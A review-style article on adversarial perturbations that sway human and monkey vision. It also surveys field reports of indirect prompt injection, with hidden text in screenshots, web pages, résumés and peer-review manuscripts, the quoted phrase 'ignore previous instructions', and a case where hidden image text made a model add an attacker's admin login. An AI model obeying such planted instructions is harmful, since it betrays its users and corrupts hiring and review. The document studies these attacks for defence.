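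The strongest evidence comes from pairing "cat" with "truck". Participants had to choose the more cat-like image in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Someone who always picked the sharper or more distorted copy would agree with the networks under one question and disagree under the other, scoring 50% overall. People scored above 50%, so they must have been responding to something related to the question. The weakness of this design is that the question makes little sense, so participants may have had very different ideas of what makes one photograph of an omelette more cat-like than another.

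The bias appeared for every class that Veerabadran and colleagues tested and grew with ε. It did not come from a few unusual images and was no stronger for more conspicuous perturbations. Images that biased people more also tended to have a larger effect on a network that was not used to generate them, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.29).

In the cat-and-truck experiment, people chose the predicted image on 52% of trials at ε = 2. If each person's 96 choices were split evenly among the four values of ε, 24 of them were at ε = 2. Guessing would give 12 matches with the networks, and a rate of 52% gives about 12.5. That difference of half a choice is far too small to show that any one person was influenced, and the effect is detectable only when the choices of hundreds of people are combined. The participants did not notice the effect either. They typically felt their choices were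 arbitrary, according to Elsayed and Mozer.

Given the same two-way choice, a network that had not been used to make the images picked the predicted image on 85.3% of trials. That is 35 points above chance, about 18 times the 2-point effect in people. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute a little of the gap to lapses of attention, which pull people's scores towards 50%. They suspect that most of it comes from real differences in vision. People learn from a moving, three-dimensional world and use sight for many purposes besides naming objects. The human visual system also has many feedback connections, which most image classifiers lack.

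### Which network makes the more persuasive image

A *convolutional* network examines small neighbourhoods of pixels and builds up larger patterns in stages, an arrangement loosely inspired by the primate visual system. A *self-attention* network divides the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. If perturbations swayed people because the networks resembled the brain's wiring, those made with convolutional networks should sway people more.

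Veerabadran and colleagues trained convolutional and self-attention networks on the same data and repeated the cat-and-truck design with about 380 people. Participants chose in the predicted direction 51.5% of the time with the convolutional networks' images and 52.5% with the self-attention networks' images. Both results were reliably above 50%, but the difference between them could have been due to chance.

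A more sensitive test compared the two types of network directly. In this test, 396 people saw two copies of a photograph, one perturbed by each type of network towards the same class at ε = 16, and chose the copy that looked more like that class. They preferred the self-attention version by 10 to 13 percentage points, with a Cohen's d of 0.91.

The self-attention perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people tended to prefer the copy whose perturbation had stronger edges. Self-attention networks also rely somewhat more on shape and less on texture, as people do. Differences in brightness or contrast did not explain the preference. But both copies were perturbed toward the same class, so the researchers could not reverse the question as they had with cats and trucks. Some of the large effect could therefore come from a general preference for images with clearer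 structure.

The comparison does count against an explanation based on brain-like wiring. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle statistical regularities in natural images. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' account of non-robust features. People may be sensitive to some of these features, but they give them far less weight than a classifier does.

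### From 52% to a million choices

A bias of 2 percentage points can change many choices when many people are involved. If people guessed in a million choices between two images, each image would get about 500,000. At 52%, the favoured image would get about 520,000. Random variation in a million guesses is typically about 500, so the extra 20,000 would be unmistakable in the total, even though no individual could detect the bias. Veerabadran and colleagues raise this concern, noting that software can automatically generate perturbed images aimed at a chosen effect.

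Extending this result to votes or purchases would be a mistake, because the experiment removed almost every reason for choosing other than the perturbation. Participants chose which of two nearly identical images looked more like a cat, and both images showed an omelette, which didn't help them decide. A voter can consider the candidates' parties, records and quite different faces, and a shopper can consider the price.

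The formula that turns a classifier's score into a probability gives a rough sense of how much this matters. Moving a choice from 50% to 52% takes an increase of 0.08 in the score:

ln(0.52/0.48) ≈ 0.08.

Suppose someone is already 95% likely to choose an option for other reasons. Adding 0.08 to the score raises this to about 95.4%, or about 3,700 extra choices in a million. For someone already 99% likely to choose it, the gain is fewer than 800 in a million. This assumes that the perturbation adds the same amount to the score however much else the person knows, which nobody has shown.

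Experiments provide direct evidence that clear content overrides the perturbation. When participants had to classify one altered image at a time, with the correct class among the options, they made relatively few errors even at ε = 16. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) likewise found in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* that people's category reports stay highly stable under small perturbations made with standard networks, though perturbations made with robustified networks have much stronger effects.

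The larger obstacle is that the participants were judging resemblance. Making an image look very slightly more like a cat does not make anyone want to buy what it shows. A perturbation that influenced a purchase or a vote would have to act on desire or trust. The 52% figure measures neither, and is best read as a sensitive measurement of what human vision registers.

### Subliminal priming

Fears about messages that influence people without being noticed are older than adversarial images. In 1957 the market researcher James Vicary announced that he had flashed "Drink Coca-Cola" and "Eat popcorn" on a cinema screen in New Jersey, too briefly for the audience to see, and that sales of both had risen. The story alarmed the public and led broadcasters to ban the technique. In 1962 Vicary admitted that the experiment had been a gimmick and that he had too little data to draw any conclusion.

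The general idea has some experimental support, even though his story did not hold up. In *subliminal priming*, a word or picture that a person does not consciously see influences a later response. In 2006 the psychologists Johan Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus flashed the name of an iced tea brand at participants and then offered them a choice of drinks. The hidden name made people more likely to choose that brand, but only if they were already thirsty. As in the experiments with perturbed pairs, the signal had a measurable effect when people had to choose immediately and had little reason to prefer one option.

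Veerabadran and colleagues mention the priming literature as a precedent for influences whose cause people cannot identify. The precedent is uneven because other laboratories have failed to reproduce some of the literature's best-known claims about effects on complex behaviour. The concealment also differs, because a subliminal word disappears before anyone can read it, while a perturbation stays on the screen for as long as the viewer looks, even if the viewer dismisses it as noise. In the 2018 experiment, the brief exposure made the whole photograph hard to see, but the perturbation itself was not hidden.

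The two methods also differ in how someone would choose the signal. An advertiser who flashes a brand name already knows what the words mean. Someone perturbing an image has to find a pattern that biases people in the desired direction, and can use a network to search for one automatically. The search works only to the extent that the network responds to the same features as people.

### Trust, liking and everyday choices

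In 2018, *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* raised the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the politician seem unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. Five years later, Veerabadran and colleagues listed the effect on perceived trustworthiness as an open question. No experiment published since 2024 appears to test whether small perturbations change trust or liking. The closest studies used larger, visible changes.

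Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Persuasion*, optimised pictures to appeal to vision-language models and then showed them to people. An image editor altered pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates, changing features such as lighting, background or clothing while keeping the main subject recognisable. A model then chose between the versions. Over many rounds, this process produced images that models strongly preferred.

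In online experiments with 154 people, these versions appealed to human viewers too. When shown two versions of an image, people chose the original about 30% of the time and the optimised one 62% to 68% of the time, depending on the method. They chose versions made with a simple request to make the picture more appealing, with no optimisation, 56% to 62% of the time.

Most of the effect on people therefore came from ordinary improvements to the images. Only one of the three optimisation methods produced images that people reliably preferred to those with simple edits. The changes, which included warmer light, plants and business clothes, were all visible, and some may be reasonable grounds for a choice. Cherep and colleagues deliberately avoided imperceptible perturbations, so the result shows that models and people favour some of the same visible features but does not test hidden influence.

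Emotion was harder to shift. In *Regressor-Guided Image Editing Shifts Emotion and Disengagement Timing in Social Media*, Gebhardt, Willardt and colleagues (2025) tried to make images less emotionally gripping so that people would spend less time online. They trained a network to predict how pleasant and arousing people would find an image, then used its predictions to guide three kinds of editing. Two changed only properties such as colour and contrast, while the third could change the content, for example by adding clothing, altering an expression or making a person look older.

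All three kinds of edit brought the network's predictions closer to a calm, neutral response. When 56 people rated the pictures, only the edits to content moved their ratings to neutral and reduced arousal without making the pictures look worse. The colour and contrast edits did not reliably reduce arousal, and people noticed the loss of quality. The main practical difficulty in manipulating trust with a perturbation is that a change can alter the predictions of an emotion-predicting network while leaving people's feelings much as they were.

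Even the content edits had little effect in a more realistic setting. Gebhardt and colleagues compared a social media feed containing the edits with an unaltered feed and a black-and-white one, using 182 people in total. Reported emotions and total time spent in the feed did not differ reliably between the edited and unaltered versions. Among people who chose to leave before time ran out, those with the edited feed left sooner, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and it excludes everyone who stayed. Participants rated their emotions only once, after browsing, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. A study of this size is far too small to detect a bias of 2 percentage points, like the one at ε = 2.

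## Experiments on people: stronger effects from more human-like networks

The small biases in the 2023 experiments came from perturbations made with ordinary networks. That same year, Gaziv and colleagues compared the effects of altering pictures with ordinary and robustified networks. Perturbations from an ordinary network had little effect on people, while those from robustified networks changed what most people said they saw.

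All four networks used to guide the perturbations were versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One had ordinary training, and the other three were trained on adversarial images of different strengths. Each network guided two kinds of perturbation. One made the correct category less likely, whatever replaced it, and the other made a chosen wrong category more likely. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, then had unlimited time to pick one of nine categories (dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab or insect). Unlike in the 2018 experiment, no burst of random patterns followed the picture.

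### Measuring a perturbation by its length

Gaziv and colleagues did not cap the change to each pixel value. They capped the overall length of the change, calculated as in Pythagoras's theorem:

‖δ‖ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²),

where each δ is the change to one of the picture's 150,528 values, on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest possible change, from an all-black picture to an all-white one, has a length of √150,528, or about 388.

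Natural photographs are typically about 130 apart on this scale. People tolerate random changes up to a length of about 30. Their error rate was 13.4% for pictures with such changes and 11.6% for untouched ones, according to the supplement to the study's published version, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Gaziv and colleagues therefore focused on lengths up to 30, where researchers had presumed human perception was stable.

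A length of 30 is equivalent to changing every value by about 20 levels out of 255. The largest budget in the 2023 tests of small biases, ε = 16, limited perturbations of a picture this size to a length of 24. The strongest perturbations in the two studies were therefore broadly similar in size, though the tasks were different.

### Disrupting and steering what people see

Perturbations of length 30 from the most effective robustified network led people to choose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. But someone guessing at random among nine categories would miss the original 89% of the time, so a perturbation that merely made the animal unrecognisable could produce the same result.

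The steering experiment rules out that explanation for many of the pictures. People chose the perturbation's target category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same length from the ordinary network had no targeted effect. Steering also worked with pictures from other sources. The rate was 51% for photographs of the same nine categories from outside the original collection and 55% for pictures from the internet and social media.

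As a control, Gaziv and colleagues blended each picture with a real photograph of the target category, limiting the change to the same length. This did not change people's answers. If two photographs are 130 apart, a change of length 30 covers only 23% of the distance between them, so the original animal still dominates the blend. Changes of the same length made using the robustified network were much more effective.

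In a follow-up at length 20, the disruption was largely the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds. The effect therefore does not depend on the very short viewing times used in the 2018 experiment, although a careful reviewer would look at a picture for longer than 800 milliseconds.

### Why the choice of network matters

A simple linear model shows how two perturbations of equal length can affect people so differently. Suppose a network's score for "cat" depends on a faint pattern that people ignore, with weight a, and on a visible shape, with weight b. Treat the two as directions at right angles in the space of possible pictures. The perturbation of length L that raises the score most divides its length in proportion to the weights, so the part that alters the shape has length

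L × b / √(a² + b²).

If L = 30 and an ordinary network relies heavily on the faint pattern, with a = 10 and b = 1, the visible shape changes by only about 3. If robust training reduces a to 0.5, the shape changes by about 27. A person who responds only to the shape would barely be affected by the first perturbation but might see a different animal in the second.

Robust training has this effect because it penalises reliance on the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues identified. The remaining features are harder to reverse and more likely to be ones that people use, so an attacker who follows the network's gradient has to change something that matters to people.

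Training a network on larger perturbations does not always make it more effective at influencing people. Of the three robustified networks, the one trained on perturbations of length 3 was the most effective. The one trained at length 1 had less influence, and the one trained at length 10 disrupted people's answers less for a given size of perturbation.

Research using models of the brain points to the same difference. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) used networks to predict brain scans of four people looking at photographs. All the networks predicted the scans about equally well. However, perturbations that strongly shifted one ordinary network's prediction often failed to shift another's, while those made with robustified networks carried over and changed the pictures in meaningful ways. They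 did not scan anyone looking at the altered pictures, so their evidence concerns models of the brain.

Recordings from monkeys test this more directly. In *Feature accentuation along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, an ordinary ResNet-50 and a robustified version predicted neural responses to natural photographs almost equally well, but pictures made with the robustified version changed the neurons' firing much more precisely and predictably. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) describes such pictures as more "shape-like" and those from other networks as more "texture-like", which fits the idea that robust training shifts a network towards features that brains use.

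### Hidden signal or visible change?

Length is a crude measure of how much a picture has changed. A budget of 30 is enough to change 7,500 pixels, about 15% of the picture, by 51 levels in each colour, which could darken an outline or paint in the rough shape of a face. Random noise of the same length is spread over the whole picture, and much of it cancels out between neighbouring pixels. So people's tolerance of random changes is a poor guide to whether they would tolerate or overlook a structured change.

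Gaziv and colleagues also made pictures with a cap on how much each pixel could change, as in most attacks on classifiers, and judged by eye that the effects were comparable. Concentrating the change in one place therefore probably doesn't fully explain the effects.

The perturbations from robustified networks are mostly not hidden signals, because someone who answers "cat" has noticed something cat-like in the picture, but they might not notice that it was altered. Participants did not see the original beside the altered copy and reported only a category, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether they suspected tampering.

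An image altered in this way is more like a skilfully retouched photograph than a secret message, because it may mislead a person and a robustified network in the same direction about what the camera recorded. The problem is more one of false evidence than of a covert channel. It still matters for oversight, because a reviewer who checks the picture and confirms the model's answer adds no protection when the same alteration misled both.

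### Changes that taught people what to look for

Perturbations can also help people recognise what is in a picture. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used a robustified network to alter pictures so that the network's score for the correct category rose. In one experiment, 62 people identified 16 kinds of animal from photographs shown for 17 milliseconds. Their accuracy was 75% on the original photographs and 84% on versions with a perturbation of length 20. Three standard tools for improving contrast, lighting or colour had no significant effect, although they changed the pictures more, with average lengths of 26 to 106, which suggests that a change's effect on the relevant features matters more than its size.

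The researchers then tested whether altered pictures could help beginners learn unfamiliar categories. Participants learned to distinguish four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or benign and precancerous colon tissue. They practised on 128 pictures with feedback, then classified 40 new, unaltered pictures without it. In the trained groups, the first pictures had perturbations of up to length 8, about 5 levels per value if spread evenly. The limit halved with each block of 16 pictures and fell to zero for the last two blocks. These groups also started with pictures that the network rated as easy.

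Participants trained this way did better on the unaltered test pictures. Their margin above guessing was 57.6% larger than the control group's for moths, 72.3% larger for skin lesions and 33.1% larger for colon tissue. They also finished training 20% to 23% faster. The gains are more modest in raw accuracy, which the table shows for the two tasks in which Talbot and colleagues tested each part of the method separately. Guessing would give an accuracy of 25%.

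| Training pictures | Moths | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered, chosen at random | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, strongest changes first | 58% | 45% |
| Altered, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Unaltered, easier ones chosen, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
| Altered and easier, in planned order | 60% | 47% |

Choosing easier pictures worked as well as altering them, and doing both was not reliably better than doing either alone. But altering the pictures had an effect of its own, which lasted after the alterations stopped. This may be because the alterations drew attention to useful details. In pictures of one moth species, for example, they enlarged a distinctive spot on the wing.

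The same process could pass on a network's mistakes. Talbot and colleagues warn that their skin images come mostly from people with pale skin, so the network might teach learners to look for melanoma as it appears on pale skin. At larger perturbation budgets, benign moles also tended to become similar smooth blobs, which hid much of their real variety. Trainees could not easily detect such a bias, because they would learn what the disease looks like mainly from the altered pictures.

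### Steering one person apart from another

The experiments so far measured average effects on groups. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to tailor pictures to individuals. They generated ambiguous handwritten digits, such as a shape that could be a 3 or a 7. They searched for pictures that one network could not clearly classify or that two networks classified differently, and used an image generator to keep the results looking like real handwriting.

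They collected 116,715 answers from 246 people about 19,943 of these digits, then trained networks to predict the answers. Training on the whole group's answers raised prediction accuracy by about 20 percentage points, and further training on each person's own answers added about 5. This individual training improved predictions for 241 of the 246 people.

In the final experiment, 18 people took part in pairs. Each person first classified about 500 digits, and the researchers used these responses to build a network for that person. The researchers then generated about 180 new pictures for each pair, each meant to look like one digit to one person and a different digit to the partner. The two people split between the intended digits about 3 percentage points more often than with the earlier, untailored pictures. When they split, each person chose the digit intended for them about 12 points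 more often.

This is evidence that influence can be tailored to individuals, but the effect was modest and the setting was easy. The digits were ambiguous by design, so a slight preference could decide the answer. The signal also wasn't hidden, because each participant could see the whole shape and just read it differently. The method required hundreds of answers from each person, although a company that records its users' choices could collect that many without a laboratory.

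Wei and colleagues also found that some networks influenced people much more than others. When two networks favoured different digits, people chose the one favoured by CORnet (modelled on the primate visual system) or VGG (a standard convolutional network) nearly 60% of the time. The figure was about 30% for a self-attention network and for a simple multilayer network, and about 20% for logistic regression, the simplest model. Accuracy does not explain the difference, because VGG and the multilayer network both classified ordinary digits correctly about 98% of the time.

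The self-attention result conflicts with the 2023 finding that self-attention networks produced more persuasive perturbations. The two experiments used very different pictures and networks, so neither design appears to produce more persuasive perturbations in general. Neither a network's design nor its accuracy is enough to predict its influence on people, so that influence has to be measured.

### Driving chosen neurons in monkeys

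The closest experiment to a truly hidden signal measured neural activity instead of answers. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) placed electrodes in the inferior temporal cortex of three macaques, the last stage of the brain's pathway for recognising objects. They typically recorded from about ten sites at a time, each of which picked up several neurons.

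On the first day, the researchers recorded the monkeys' responses to more than 10,000 photographs. Overnight, they fitted a robustified network to those responses and used it to alter new photographs, aiming to raise activity at a chosen site while leaving the others unchanged. The next day, they showed the monkeys the original and altered versions.

At one site, responses to 50 unaltered photographs ranged from 54 to 294 spikes per second, while responses to the altered versions averaged 514. The researchers also targeted patterns of activity across several sites. For single pictures, the intended change was 2.6 times as large as the unintended change. Averaging over pictures raised this ratio to 4.9, because the unintended changes differed from one picture to the next and partly cancelled out.

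The researchers inspected the perturbations themselves and judged them nearly imperceptible. They did not test whether the monkeys noticed the perturbations, or whether the neural changes affected what the monkeys perceived or did. They suggest that such changes might reach areas such as the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, without disturbing normal vision, but they call this speculative. They recorded only a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in the region, so they could have missed changes elsewhere.

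The network's predictions suggest that an attacker would also need a different perturbation for each picture, because no single one would work on all of them. The researchers mention augmented-reality glasses as a possible way to alter what someone sees, but the glasses would have to compute each perturbation almost as fast as the scene changed.

### A better model of human vision is a better guide

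The more closely a network's sensitivities match a person's, the more of each perturbation affects that person. Some mismatch remains, and Gaziv and colleagues found that people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robustified network did to be disrupted equally often. They regard their results as a lower bound, because a more accurate model of human vision might produce smaller or more reliable changes.

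A network can be a good guide without drawing the line between categories where people do, because it only has to identify some changes that matter to people. Reznik and colleagues found that robustified networks often disagree with people. On the pictures made to divide them, the networks did no better than guessing, even where all ten viewers agreed. This seems to conflict with the results above, but Reznik and colleagues note that partial agreement is enough for perturbations to carry over.

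The type of robust training may also explain part of the conflict. Reznik and colleagues tested networks trained against perturbations with a cap on the change to each pixel. Gaziv and colleagues found that networks trained this way were significantly less effective for steering people's perception than networks trained with a cap on the perturbation's overall size. Among the 17 additional networks that Reznik and colleagues tested, those more resistant to attack did not agree more closely with people, so robustness is only a rough proxy for human-like vision.

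Making vision models more human-like could leave fewer signals that a model detects and people miss, but it would also give anyone with access to the model a better tool for finding changes that influence people. Gaziv and colleagues warn that their findings could help malicious actors subtly disrupt people's perception without their consent.

None of these experiments tested how far that influence extends beyond perception, such as whether an altered picture can change a belief, a purchase or a vote. Participants named animals, digits, moths or diseased tissue, in laboratories or in short online tasks, and had no stake in the answer beyond a small payment.

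To make a face seem more trustworthy, an attacker would need a network that predicts people's trust as accurately as a robustified classifier predicts what they see. The emotion-predicting network that Gebhardt and colleagues used did not predict people's responses that accurately when colour and contrast were changed. A robustified predictor of emotion or trust might do better, and testing one on people would show whether the results for object categories extend to such judgments.

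## Reports from deployed systems: hidden instructions and hidden labels

The best-documented hidden signals in everyday systems are much cruder than perturbations that sway a person or a model, which take a neural network and a good deal of computing to find. Often the signal is just a sentence in white type on a white page. A person can't see it, but software that extracts the page's text passes it to a language model with everything else. If the sentence is an instruction, the model may follow it as though its user had given it. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*.

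One confirmed document is enough to show that people hide instructions, but field reports are poor evidence of how often they do. Estimating a rate requires knowing how many documents the investigators searched, and few reports give that number. Many reports also come from companies that sell protection or compete with the product they criticise, and these companies have more reason to publish a successful attack than a failed one.

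### From perturbed pixels to planted sentences

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues asked in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* whether models trained to be helpful and harmless would stay that way when an attacker chose the input. Automated text attacks were unreliable at the time, but a brute-force search showed that some inputs could break the models. Attacking through images was much easier, and perturbed pictures could make the vision-language models of 2023 produce abusive text. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's 2026 trials showed that perturbations still work on commercial models.

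Current models can also read text in images, so an attacker can write an instruction there without computing a gradient. The researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes such an attack on Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in AI assistant. The attacker puts barely visible text in an image, and a user takes a screenshot and asks the assistant about it. The assistant extracts the text and treats it as part of the user's request. Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser maker Brave, report the same weakness in *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* and call indirect prompt injection a systemic problem for AI browsers.

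Plain text can also hide instructions. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each text character, includes some characters with no visible shape. A message spelled out in these characters is invisible to a person, but a model receives them and can sometimes read it.

A July 2026 announcement from the security company DeepKeep lacks details that vendors' reports tend to leave out. According to IT-Online, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. An image in the project's files contained hidden instructions, and the model also added a login system with administrator access for the attacker. Slanting the text was enough to get it past scanners that look for writing in images, though the model could still read it. DeepKeep named four models from OpenAI and Anthropic as susceptible and said that success rates varied, but the report doesn't include the rates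 or any information on whether anyone has used the attack outside a test.

### How often web pages contain hidden instructions

The best estimate of how common these instructions are comes from Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang's *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026). They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a public archive of the web from October 2025, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then reviewed the matches to remove tutorials and news articles about the subject. This left 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. They found more using two search tools for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387.

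At least 87% of the instructions would have been invisible to people visiting the pages. Most were in parts of a page that browsers never display, such as comments in the code or the headers that a server sends with each page. Others were in the page itself but were too small or too pale to see, or were covered by something else.

Few of the instructions were meant to steal anything, and only 13 were requests for secrets. The most common one was for the model to return random numbers, apparently to spoil the data that automated programs collect. More than 4,000 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, and about 3,100 were meant to make a visiting AI agent reveal itself. About 1,500 promoted a product, a source or a job candidate.

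Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether models follow the hidden instructions. They took 100 of the instructions, each on its original page, and gave the page to 13 models in four formats, asking for a summary. The models followed the hidden instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when the model received only the page's plain text and 1.1% when it received the page's full code. Part of the difference arose because the code was too long for some models, which produced no summary. But the code also shows that a passage is invisible to visitors, and extracting the plain text removes that clue. In six trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction but still followed it.

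These figures cover only summaries, not agents that can send email or spend money. The count is also a lower bound, because the search could find only known phrases in text. It would have missed instructions in pictures, most instructions in other languages, and any that a site shows only to AI agents.

Google's scan of the archive, published in April 2026, found a similar mixture. SecurityWeek lists pranks, attempts to deter AI agents, tricks to improve search rankings, helpful guidance and some malicious attacks. Google reports that most of its initial matches were educational material about prompt injection, so an unchecked count would be far too high. The scan excluded social media. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes the researchers as saying they saw no significant amount of advanced attacks, which suggested to them that attackers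 had not yet adopted the published methods at scale. That may be changing. Google also found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Khodayari and colleagues.

Google does not expect a permanent fix for indirect prompt injection. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that it is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on".

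### Hidden text in job applications

Job applicants have a clearer motive to hide instructions than most website owners do. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruiting software company. Their program looked for text that was tiny or nearly the same colour as its background, then asked a language model whether someone had hidden it on purpose. It flagged 2,030 résumés, about 1%.

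The true share could be somewhat lower or much higher. When Zhang and colleagues checked a sample by hand, about 86% of the program's flags were correct, which would reduce the total to about 1,750. They still call 1% a conservative lower bound because the program may have missed some hidden text. They found none in 100 résumés that both this program and a second detector had cleared, but that result is compatible with a rate of up to about 3%, so the detectors could have missed more hidden text than they found.

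In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was a list of skills or invented experience rather than an instruction. A program would count it as qualifications, but a recruiter would never see it. The practice is older than AI screening. In the data set that goes back furthest, the rate was between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were probably targeting ordinary keyword search. It rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in the second half of 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that publicity about prompt injection caused the rise and fear of detection caused the fall, though their data cannot confirm either explanation. The presence of hidden text does not show that it got anyone an interview.

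### Instructions to AI reviewers in research papers

The best-documented cases are in scientific papers, because anyone can download the files and check them. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported hidden instructions in 17 *preprints* (papers posted online before peer review) with lead authors from 14 institutions in eight countries. The instructions targeted reviewers who ask a chatbot to assess a paper.

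Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 such papers. *Nature* also counted 18, with authors from 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. In ten of the papers on Lin's list, the hidden text was only an instruction to write a positive review, in some cases without mentioning any negatives. Three contained a full outline for the review, with four "outstanding" strengths and a list of trivial weaknesses. Several of the prompts had identical wording, which suggests that authors copied the idea from one another.

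Some authors called the practice inappropriate and planned to withdraw their papers. Others said they had set a trap for lazy reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin rejects this defence because the instructions all favoured the author. A real trap would use a harmless or absurd instruction, such as one to review a different paper.

The 18 papers are probably only part of the total, because an author gains most from a hidden instruction during review and can delete it before posting the paper publicly. Lin found no cases in published, peer-reviewed papers in July 2025, but one had been reported by November 2026. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that the publisher Taylor & Francis retracted an article in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* that contained a hidden prompt. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how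 hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026) reports that the authors confirmed they had inserted it.

Retraction Watch also describes a preprint with an instruction hidden inside a graph, in tiny letters exactly the same colour as the graph. Nick Brown, who investigates research misconduct, found it by searching the file for the word "Ignore". The version published in a journal did not contain the text, which is consistent with authors cleaning up their files.

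It is less clear whether the instructions work. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a real one that demanded a positive review with no negatives. The model still listed negatives, and its review was just as favourable without the instruction. In Lin's own test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user had explicitly asked for criticism. But Lin also cites an experiment in which more carefully designed text raised the average score from 5.34 to 7.99, and *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites other controlled studies in which hidden instructions raised ratings. Hidden instructions can therefore raise scores substantially if they have been tested, though a crude command copied from another paper may have little effect.

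Authors may be able to sway an AI reviewer without hiding anything in their papers. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) used a program to reword papers' abstracts without changing the science. This raised the rating by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash as the reviewer and by 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper. An editor who read every word of the new abstract would have trouble telling the manipulation from ordinary editing.

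### Conferences that set the trap themselves

In 2026 the organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used the same trick to check one group of reviewers, who had agreed not to use language models. According to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organisers compiled a list of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper and hid an instruction in the file for any language model to include both in its review. A reviewer who pasted the model's answer into the form would submit the two phrases without knowing that they were a signal.

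The random draw protects honest reviewers even if the phrases are quite ordinary. Suppose a review written by a person happens to contain 20 of the 170,000 phrases. The chance that the organisers had drawn two of those 20 for that paper is about

(20/170,000)² ≈ 1 in 72 million.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated a 0.0001 chance of even one false match among all the reviews under the no-AI rule. A person also read every flagged review to check whether the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only mentioning it.

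The check caught 795 reviews by 506 people. The organisers removed those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because a reviewer responsible for each had broken the rule. The 795 reviews were about 1% of the conference's total, but some reviewers were allowed some use of AI, so the share among those who had promised to use none must be higher. The trap also missed anyone who reworded the answer or found the instruction, and word of it had spread early in the reviewing period. In tests before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time.

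That rate is far above the 1.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured on web pages. The most likely reason is that the conference's instruction was compatible with the task. A model can add two phrases and still write the review its user wanted, but returning random numbers would mean not writing the summary. If so, an instruction that asks for a small addition is more likely to work and harder for the user to notice.

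NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, hid instructions in its papers later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that the hidden text became visible when Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, converted a paper to another file format. Auer wrongly assumed that the authors had put it there and rejected the paper, then reversed the decision after finding similar text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake without discovering it. The organisers say they tell any reviewer who asks about the text not to penalise the authors.

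Auer also objects that such a trap treats reviewers as suspects. Nihar Shah, who led the effort at ICML, told The Transmitter that researchers there had shown "overwhelming support" for it because they were tired of reviews pasted from AI.

### Product photos that change a model's choice

Cherep and colleagues showed people edited photographs, a visual counterpart to the reworded abstracts. In their main experiments, from February 2026, nine models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, chose between original and edited versions of product photos and similar pictures. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and set aside choices that depended on the order.

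A single request to make the picture more appealing raised the edited version's chance of being chosen by 20 to 40 percentage points. Two of the three methods for refining the edits over many rounds often added another 10 to 30 points. The successful changes were easy to see, such as showing a house at twilight with a lush garden. When the researchers had an editor even out the lighting and backgrounds of both pictures before the model chose, the bias shrank but did not disappear.

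This was a laboratory test of commercial models, not a report of sellers editing photographs this way. Someone who asks an agent to pick a lamp misses the signal because they see the recommendation, and perhaps the winning photograph, but have no unedited version to compare it with. Even if they saw the edited photograph, they would have little reason to think that its background had decided the choice.

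### Watermarks

Developers also use the perceptual gap to label AI-generated images with *watermarks*, faint patterns that a detector can read but people do not notice. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (Guan, Arosemena and colleagues, 2026) explains that a watermark, unlike a steganographic message, is designed mainly to survive whatever happens to the image. People may know that it exists.

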